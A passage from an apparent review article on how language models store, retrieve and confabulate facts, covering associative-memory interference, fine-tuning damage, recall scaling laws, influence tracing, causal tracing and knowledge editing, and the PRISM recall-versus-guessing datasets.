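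Every query also picks up a little of every other stored fact. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so with N facts in d dimensions, the noise in each answer's score is roughly √N / d. With 10,000 facts in 1,600 dimensions, the noise is about 0.06, which is too small to matter against a signal of 1. With a million facts it is about 0.6, and at least one of the many wrong answers will usually score higher than the right one. The proof also assumes that every subject has a different answer. When subjects share answers, the capacity can drop to about d, because their overlaps add up on the shared answer, as they did in the last row of the table.

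MLP layers can suppress much of this. Nichani and colleagues showed that an MLP can work as a memory that raises each overlap to a power before using it. With a power of 3, overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6 shrink to 0.51 and 0.22, so the shared answer "Sweden" has a strength of 0.73 instead of 1.4. Vague resemblances then contribute much less, but an unseen name that is very close to several stored ones can still get a strong answer.

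Their keys are random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its subject representations and tends to give similar names similar vectors. This makes useful guesses possible but also puts unknown subjects close to known ones. Training also does more than add facts together, because common facts come up more often and each adjustment depends on the errors the model still makes. A transformer also has many layers, rescales its vectors between them and ends with probabilities that sum to 1, so a strength of 0.6 somewhere inside it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence in the answer.

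In theory, a transformer can also store facts in more than one type of component. In experiments with one-layer transformers, Nichani and colleagues found that a model with a smaller MLP could store the same facts if it had more attention weights. They leave open whether large models store facts this way.

### Training on people who don't exist

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of thousands of invented people, which let them control the material much as psychologists control word lists. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute could be worked out from another, so a model could do better than guessing from overall frequencies only by storing facts about individuals. The test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen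 for that person, so it could not answer by repeating a training sentence verbatim.

They measured loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The no-knowledge baseline is the loss from predicting only by how common each university is. A model can get below this baseline only if it has learned something about individuals. If its loss is above the baseline, it would have had a lower loss by ignoring the name and using only those frequencies.

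The models learned in three phases. They quickly picked up the general statistics and reached the baseline. They then stayed at the baseline for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. After this plateau, they began to learn where each person had studied. The pattern held for larger models, up to 400 million parameters, and for a recurrent model with no attention.

The attention patterns changed during the plateau, even though performance didn't. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at various points in training, then trained a new one from scratch while forcing it to use the saved model's attention patterns. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the saved model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because early attention goes to the words that indicate the type of attribute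 and neglects the name. So the model develops the route that carries information from the name to the answer before it learns the facts.

Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns in a similar order when there are many more subjects than relations. It goes through what they call the hallucination stage, when its answers depend only on the relation. If asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. This closely resembles the guided guessing that Cao and colleagues found in BERT.

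Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the models' predictions for these people roughly matched the overall statistics, which is the best possible without knowing the individuals. Soon after the plateau, as the models gained knowledge about the people in the training data, their loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline because they had begun to predict specific, wrong attributes with too much confidence.

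The type of reconstruction changed when recall began. Before then, the models predicted answers from the relation and spread their probability sensibly. Afterwards, their predictions also depended on the name, even when it was an unseen name that shouldn't have affected them. An associative memory would behave this way when given a key that partly overlaps with stored ones. This is stronger evidence than the usual observation that models make things up, because the names carried no information. With real names, the same overlap would often produce correct answers.

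The models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had seen, giving their top answer less probability on average and spreading the rest more widely. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that one can detect such errors "to some extent", but they compared averages for the two groups and did not measure how well confidence distinguishes individual answers in one group from those in the other. They also suggest that storing facts about more people in a network of the same size would bring the keys closer together and shrink the gap in confidence. The linear model predicts the same, but they did not test it experimentally.

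### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. Around 2023, many researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't already know would teach it to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions, taking its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as "highly known" if all ten top answers were right and as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. The categories in between are less reliable evidence of recall. When asked for Scott McGrew's occupation, the model gave top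 answers that included "film director" and "actor", and samples that included "musician" and "journalist". He is a journalist, so the fact counted as weakly known, but guessing from a list of common occupations would produce the same result.

PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear equation:

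accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

with accuracy in percentage points and both shares taken from the whole training set. The equation accounted for 86 per cent of the variance. When they trained only on unknown facts until the model had learned them all, its accuracy on highly known facts fell to 55.8 per cent. It was 95.6 per cent if they stopped early, when the model had learned few of the new facts.

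This result is consistent with fine-tuning teaching a model to answer without knowledge, but also with the new facts damaging the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues found evidence of damage. When they fine-tuned their models on new invented people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed. A tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the damage is to the facts stored in the MLP layers.

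Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared these explanations directly. They gave models new facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If fine-tuning taught a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of fact should do harm. If the new facts used up limited space, the harm should depend on how many there were. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew steeply with their number. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could make mistakes about Milan. But a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting.

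The toy memory behaves the same way. Suppose it stores a new fact, v₃, under the key (0.8, 0.6, 0). Lindgren's key now returns v₁ + 0.8v₃, which is her answer mixed with much of someone else's. If the new key were (0, 0, 1) instead, her answer wouldn't change.

Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the damage is avoidable. Ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set by about 15 percentage points. When they penalised the model for departing from the output of an earlier copy of itself, the drop was only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention weights also preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones.

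All of this concerns questions that the model used to answer correctly. A habit of answering could still explain errors about subjects it never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions by imitating the answers they learned for unknown examples. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like interference. Both processes may be at work. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a fact labeled as recalled before fine-tuning is still recalled afterwards.

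### A scaling law for recall

If stored facts interfere with one another, recall should depend on how strongly the model has stored a fact and how much room it has to keep facts apart. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictable Confabulations* by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked the resulting 8,913 references. References suit this test because a model can guess a likely author or journal but is unlikely to guess the exact title of a real paper.

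The score for each reference combined accuracy with relevance to the topic. For 16 models of known size and conventional design, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula predicts 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For rural school dropout, with 32 works, it predicts 0.04 and 0.35.

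The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds 18. Smith and colleagues report 74 to 94 per cent within single model families, but each of those fits uses only three to six models.

They interpret the curve as a signal-to-noise ratio. Each fact has a signal that grows with its frequency in the training data. The other facts create a noise floor of about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. The model recalls a fact if its signal is above this floor. This is the same interference as in the linear memory, except that more common facts have stronger signals. Larger models should therefore recall rarer things. Consistent with this, the median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B produced had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

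The errors at the lower end of the curve look like reconstruction from very general patterns. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references but used only 62 surnames for their first authors, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. In the middle of the curve, models often named a real paper with the wrong year, journal or co-author. Those references are probably part recall and part reconstruction, which supports the mixture view, although some may be inventions that resemble a real paper by chance.

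The evidence for the signal-to-noise account is indirect. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it suited the account, and they acknowledge that the data don't uniquely support it. They had no access to the training data, so they used the number of works on a topic as a proxy for how often a model saw it. They also didn't vary frequency independently of other factors. Matthew Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but his co-authors handled the comparison with human raters. In that comparison, the service agreed with the raters 94.4 per cent of the time and never accepted a fake reference.

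The curve suggests that larger models won't remove the problem soon. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, so the extrapolation is imprecise.

### Tracing answers back to documents

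A more direct approach is to ask which training documents an answer came from. The answer looks like recall if it depends on a document that states the fact, and like reconstruction if it depends on documents about similar names. The causal theory of memory makes the same distinction for people.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model for every document, so the estimate compares the change to the weights that would make the answer more likely with the change that training on the document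 would produce.

With the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions, compared with 30 per cent for the larger model. For mathematical questions the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, and the influential documents tended to show how to do that type of calculation. So factual answers seem to depend more on documents that contain them. Many factual questions had no such document in the top 500, but the reason is unclear, because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data and may not have included the one that mattered.

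In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training text for the ones that most influenced its answers to 5,415 factual prompts. For 51.5 per cent of the facts, at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. An ordinary text search found such a passage for 84.5 per cent. But one extra training step on a passage from the text search raised the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.83 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for a passage chosen by the influence method.

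*DATE-LM* (2025) confirms that influence methods are poor at finding the passages that state a fact. For the small model Pythia-1B, text search scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 means that a supporting example always comes first, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.35. Even so, the extra training step shows that the passages Chang and colleagues found do affect the answer, though many of them support it without stating the fact.

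Chang and colleagues' model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage that most influenced the answer was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. They suggest that in such cases the model falls back on statistical associations, such as the one between names and nationalities. Likewise, when the model said that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the most influential passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam.

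Other results are noise, such as the page about a comics podcast that ranked as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit. The method can also miss real sources, because a model may learn a very common fact so early that by the end of training the passages stating it barely affect the weights. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models and later in training, which suggests that better models rely more on text that states the fact.

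A simpler test than measuring influence is to check whether the fact was in the training data at all. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) did this for nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. One model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6 per cent of real Google search questions when the text contained the answer, and 0.8 per cent when it apparently did not. The larger models in the family were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in five or fewer.

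Guesses are rarely right on open questions such as who sang a particular song. But models also answer many questions wrongly even when their training text contains the answer. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found in *HALoGEN* that Llama models often named the wrong college for US senators even though the right one was in C4, a large web collection that they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

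Answers that look invented may have a source. Ravichander and colleagues searched text corpora for the nonexistent software packages that models import when they write Python code. Of 29 such packages from Llama 3 70B, 21 appeared in C4, and those from other models often had sources too. The names they examined included those of local files, outdated packages and parts of other packages. A false answer of this kind might therefore be accurate recall of something that doesn't apply.

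To label an answer reliably as recall, one would want to know that it depends on the documents that state the fact. Removing a single document won't show this if hundreds of others repeat the fact. Removing all of them and retraining would, but this is too expensive for large models. *DataDignity* (2026) offers a cheaper method, which is to train an existing model further on fabricated encyclopedia articles and then ask about their contents. No other document states these facts, so a correct answer is either recall or luck. Asking the same questions of a copy that wasn't trained on the articles would show how often it is luck.

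## How a model retrieves a fact it knows

Training documents can show where a model learned a fact, but not how the model retrieves it. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Most researchers who have looked inside models describe three steps between the prompt and the answer.

First, MLP layers in the lower and middle parts of the network add attributes of the Space Needle to the representation at its name. These layers can't use the question because it comes after the name. Second, information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the vector at the final token. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use that vector to select "Seattle" from the attributes at the name and carry it to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

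This account comes from work published between 2022 and 2024, mostly on small models. Researchers have since changed several parts of it, but *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls a version of it the "canonical picture".

### Damaging a name and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found the first step with a method called causal tracing. They ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually ruined the answer. In the third, they added noise again but put back one of the vectors from the first run, then let the model continue as usual. If the right answer recovers, that vector carries information the answer depends on. They measured two quantities:

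total effect = P(answer, clean run) − P(answer, noisy run)

indirect effect = P(answer, noisy run with one vector restored) − P(answer, noisy run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a later example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43 per cent of the loss.

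Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect at the name was a new finding. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also helped, as expected, because the output is computed directly from them. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

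They then restored vectors at the name while holding its MLP layers in their noisy state. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now did little, but restoring one from higher up worked almost as well as before. The low vectors seem to identify the Space Needle, and the middle MLP layers add what the model needs to answer questions about it.

Like hiding the name in a prompt, causal tracing can't separate recall from a heuristic answer based on the name.

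### Blocking attention and reading vectors as words

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of the other two steps. The relation reaches the final token before the information about the subject does. They found this by blocking the final token from attending to parts of the prompt, nine layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, since information cut off in one layer could still get through in its neighbours. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

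To see what the subject representation contains, researchers took vectors from the middle of the network and applied the model's last step, which turns a vector into a score for every word. For "Joe Montana", the highest-scoring words in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the high-scoring words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

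In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. That share fell by about 88 per cent when the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the name, and by less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention there. This is evidence that MLP layers supply the attributes. But the measure counts any uncommon word from those paragraphs, so it shows whether a word is associated with the subject, not whether it is true of the subject. As the Sukarno example suggests, the step that loads the right answer can also load plausible wrong ones.

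For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word in an attention layer's contribution to the final token was the answer the model gave. It was in at least one attention layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. When they blocked the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2 per cent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject representation itself, so attention does more than copy the top attribute.

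In another experiment, the later attention layers received subject representations from early in the network, before the MLP layers had finished adding attributes. The extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early representations of the other words had less effect, presumably because those representations are ready much sooner.

Attention heads may store some facts as well as retrieve them. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head linked the subject's name directly to the answer.

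### Recall as a sum of votes

As described earlier, Chughtai and colleagues found that a model's answer is the sum of many contributions, whereas the three steps suggest that the model looks up one attribute and reports it. Turning the residual stream into scores is nearly linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head or MLP layer contributed to each candidate answer's score. They also divided each head's contribution among the tokens it attended to. They analysed 106 prompts, mainly with Pythia-2.8B.

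Subject heads attend mostly to the subject's name and raise the scores of its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them. One such head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. When the researchers applied a head that finds athletes' sports to the Colosseum, it produced "fight". Relation heads attend mostly to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, in nearly the same pattern for every subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the final token mostly act like relation heads. Subject heads contributed 18 per cent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent.

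The following points for "The Colosseum is in the country of" are invented, but the column for Italy roughly matches those shares.

| Source of points | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Mixed heads, from the name | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **9.9** | **6.8** | **4.1** |
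| **Total without points from the name** | **6.6** | **6.8** | **0.6** |

The model would answer "Rome", which isn't a country, if it used only the subject heads, and "Spain" if it used only the relation heads. When all the points are added, Italy's total is 3.1 higher than Spain's, which makes Italy about 22 times as likely (e³·¹).

The last row shows that if the name contributed nothing, as might happen with a building the model had never come across, the model would answer "Spain" by a narrow margin. That is the right kind of answer to the question, and a reader who didn't know the building would have no reason to doubt it. Ordinary recall thus includes a component that could produce a guess by itself. Whether it does so for unknown subjects may depend partly on internal features that regulate attention to the subject.

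The runners-up in Pythia-2.8B's predictions fit the additive account. For the Colosseum, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Asked for Stephen Hawking's university, it ranked "Cambridge" ahead of "Edinburgh", "Manchester" and "Oxford". *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also proves that a model with a single layer of attention can recall facts with one relation head and one subject head, but the proof doesn't show that large models learn this arrangement.

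The categories are only approximate. Chughtai and colleagues called something a subject head if the name accounted for over ten times as much of its contribution to the answer as the relation did, a cutoff they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, apparently because other heads had already copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". When the researchers blocked that route, the head favoured the same sports for everyone. Larger models may therefore combine subject and relation earlier, which would make their contributions harder to separate.

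### What later work confirmed and changed

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that the relation and the subject move through the model separately. The researchers took the final token's vector from one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and inserted it into another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". At certain layers, the swap produced "Berlin", the capital of Germany, because the vector already encoded the relation "capital of" but not yet the subject "France". At later layers it produced "Paris", because by then the vector contained the answer to the first prompt.

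Researchers also inserted vectors from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. Inserting the vector for "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the language of France could produce "París", with the Spanish accent. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the two models most like GPT, the relation reached the final token first, then the output language, and then the answer. The subject representation worked for questions in either language.

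The evidence for other parts of the account was weaker. EuroLLM and mT5 had the early site at the subject's name, but XGLM did not, even in English. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers also did much of the extraction. Fierro and colleagues found that, for most languages, these layers were not just passing on answers that attention had already extracted. In English, attention still did most of the extraction, so the earlier emphasis on attention may partly reflect which language researchers had tested.

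The components involved in recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both of the original sites in every language model it tested, but only the later site was active in LLaVA-type models, which attach an image reader to a language model. The underlying language model's early layers can supply facts about a named subject, but the combined model apparently doesn't use them when the subject is shown in a picture.

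Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at how the subject representation gains its attributes. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed her vector through only a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but failed if any one layer was removed. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, such sets usually included several layers, often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, which was longer and reached deeper into the network. A fact therefore has no single place where the model looks it up, and blocking one route may not stop the model from recalling it.

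Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, tested which weights can store a fact. They taught Qwen2.5-3B five-digit codes for made-up identifiers such as E000000, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They kept the original weights fixed and trained adapters, small sets of added weights, in one part of the network at a time. After training with 53 differently worded prompts, adapters in the MLP layers gave 100 per cent recall in any wording. Adapters in the attention heads' value weights, which help determine what a head copies, gave 53 per cent, and those in the query and key weights, which determine which tokens it reads from, gave 12 per cent.

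They conclude that query and key weights handle addressing while MLP weights hold the content. The 53 per cent for value weights fits earlier evidence that attention heads can store some facts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. MLP layers are much larger, so the same type of adapter had more trainable weights there. The codes were also arbitrary and learned in fine-tuning, unlike most facts a model learns in pretraining.

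With the MLP adapters in place, the model could no longer read a code given in the prompt. It scored 0 per cent, compared with 95 per cent with the query and key adapters. The original model declined to give codes for identifiers it hadn't learned, but with any of the adapters it confidently made them up. In terms of the vote count, training had taught the model what type of answer to give for every identifier, but the right answer only for those it had studied.

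### Does editing a fact show where it was?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by trying to change facts in the place where causal tracing had found them. Their method, ROME, treats part of one MLP layer as the kind of matrix memory described earlier. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it replaces the matrix W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ chosen so that W′k = v

where k is the key for "Space Needle", v is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", and C describes how keys typically vary, which helps limit damage to other facts.

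In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that shared the old answer, that answer remained more likely than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, consistent with the earlier causal tracing results.

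Hase and colleagues showed that this agreement holds only for averages. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time and edited each at various layers. If editing works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, an edit should succeed more often at layers where tracing shows a strong effect for that fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

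The average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It measures where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing tests where a change can alter the output. An edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues similarly argue that an edit works if it changes any stage the subject representation must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

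Either explanation limits what editing can show about recall. If an edit to layer 6 makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, layer 6 can control the answer. But this doesn't show that the original answer, "Seattle", came from layer 6, or that the model had stored it as a separate fact.

Editing a model also shows recall and reconstruction working together. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit didn't include the vaccine claim. The model built it from the new fact and from what famous people in medicine tend to do.

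### The limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used a short English sentence with one subject, one relation and an answer the researchers could identify from its first token. Chughtai and colleagues left out prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", where both "Paris" and "France" are right. Everyday questions rarely have this form, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to combine facts with guesses. The models were also small. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and the later studies still mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion.

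The main features have turned up in several families of models and several languages, under different methods. This is reasonable support for the broad outline, in which the model gathers information at the name and then selects from it. It is much weaker support for claims about which component does what, since those roles have already been found to differ between models of similar size.

How these studies selected answers is a bigger problem for telling recall from reconstruction. Geva and colleagues and Fierro and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues required the correct answer to be among the top ten. This made sense for studying how models use knowledge they have, but Saynova and colleagues found that some correct answers are guesses. Without wrong answers for comparison, these experiments also can't show whether the three steps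 are specific to recall or happen whenever a model answers a question about a name.

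## Whether guesses and errors use the same pathway as recall

A model that never learned where a building stands will still name a city when completing a sentence about its location. It may arrive at that city by the same three steps it uses for the Space Needle, or in some other way. To find out, researchers have to trace how the model produces guesses and wrong answers, and compare that with how it produces answers it recalls.

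Two groups studied this in 2025. Saynova and colleagues reported that models use distinct processes for recalling and guessing, while Cheang and colleagues reported that many false answers come from the same process as true ones. The two groups compared different kinds of answer, so their results are more compatible than their conclusions sound.

### Two places where retrieval can fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, were among the first to trace wrong answers through the three steps. They tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, and proposed that an error can start at either of two points. In an enrichment failure, the lower MLP layers don't load the right answer at the subject's name. In an extraction failure, those layers load the right answer, but the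 upper attention heads select a different one.

To sort the errors, they took what each MLP layer added at the last token of the name and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer reached the top 1 per cent (320 tokens in Llama 2) in at least one layer, they counted the error as an extraction failure. Extraction failures made up 78 per cent of Llama 2's errors and 70 per cent of Pythia's, but only 33 per cent of GPT-J's.

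The rule is generous. Llama 2 has 32 layers, and if a word had a random rank in each, independently of the others, its chance of reaching the top 1 per cent at least once would be

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

The layers aren't independent, which lowers the figure, but the right answer is often a well-known place or language, which tends to rank higher than a random word. For GPT-J's 28 layers, the same calculation gives 25 per cent, not far below the 33 per cent that Yu and colleagues found. Some of their extraction failures may therefore be on questions whose answers the model had never learned.

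Their interventions further supported the distinction. They looked for random noise on the name that made the model prefer the right answer, then swapped individual vectors between runs to see which ones mattered. These were mostly outputs of lower MLP layers at the name for enrichment failures, and of upper attention layers just before the answer for extraction failures.

In extraction failures, the wrong answer also had a stronger link to the subject, averaging 1.69 on Yu and colleagues' measure compared with 0.81 in enrichment failures. They suggest that this link overwhelms the right answer. They also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which would indicate slightly more certainty.

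Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a stricter test for whether the right answer is present. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each. For each question, they checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. A city was compared with other cities, so it could no longer pass just because it was a common place name. In a substantial share of the questions the models got wrong, the right answer's token still passed.

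They then raised the right token's final score to the level typical of the model's correct answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. For example, a model made to start with "Jane" can still add the wrong surname. Raising a score this way might promote almost any word, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model had stored the whole fact.

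*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) lists questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly only after the researchers switched off one attention head. When asked about the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, the model answered Greedo, another alien from the films, before the change and Jabba the Hutt after it. With the same head off, it also changed its answer for the disorder that makes people suddenly fall asleep from "cataplexy" to "narcolepsy". The model evidently had these facts, and a related wrong answer was overriding them. These are selected successes, so they don't show how many correct answers the same change would make wrong.

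### How PRISM separates recall from guessing

Saynova and colleagues designed their PRISM datasets to sort answers by how the model probably reached them, before tracing the computation behind any of them. They checked whether each prediction was a fact of the right type, such as a country when the prompt asks for one. They also checked whether the model was confident, judging by whether its answer stayed the same when the prompt was paraphrased, and whether a surface cue could have produced the answer.

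They used three filters to find cues. The first looks for an overlap in spelling, as when GPT-2 XL gave "Hell" as the original home of the invented "Olre Hellspirit". The second prompts the model for the country where the name is common. The third replaces the name with "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the same answer is still in the model's top ten. "Canada" stayed in the top ten for the invented Balo Windhair, so the model's prediction that he was a Canadian citizen probably came from the wording of the sentence.

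The three questions lead to four scenarios:

| Scenario | Example from GPT-2 XL | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | "Benjamin later joined a number of other" → "clubs" | From Wikipedia sentences |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (Berlin is right) | Real, up to 1,000 page views |
| Heuristic answer | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | Invented |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Real, at least 1,000 page views |

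A guess is an answer of the right type that appears among the top three predictions for only one paraphrase. Exact recall requires a popular subject, a correct and confident answer, and no cue that the filters can detect. For GPT-2 XL, 1,322 prompts met these criteria, but they covered only 191 facts because each fact appears in several wordings.

The filters miss some cues. They failed to explain 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects. For example, the model placed five made-up works in Japan, and three of them had "Berserk", the name of a well-known manga, in the title. The researchers therefore also required the subject to be popular before they counted an answer as recall.

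They applied the same filters to the 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used as examples of recall. The filters flagged 510 answers as having a possible cue, of which 335 could have come from the wording, 155 from the name and 20 from either. A separate check found 365 items about subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views, which the model was unlikely to have memorised, and the cue filters had flagged only about half of these. Excluding both groups left 478 items, or 40 per cent, as probable recall. Some of those could still be guesses, because the set has only one wording per fact and can't be used to test whether an answer is stable.

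Some items were odd in other ways. Every prompt of the form "is affiliated with the religion of" had the answer "Islam". In 22 items, adding noise to the subject's name made the answer more likely. Eight prompts contained the word "not". One of these was "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and its expected completion was "French".

### What changed when models guessed

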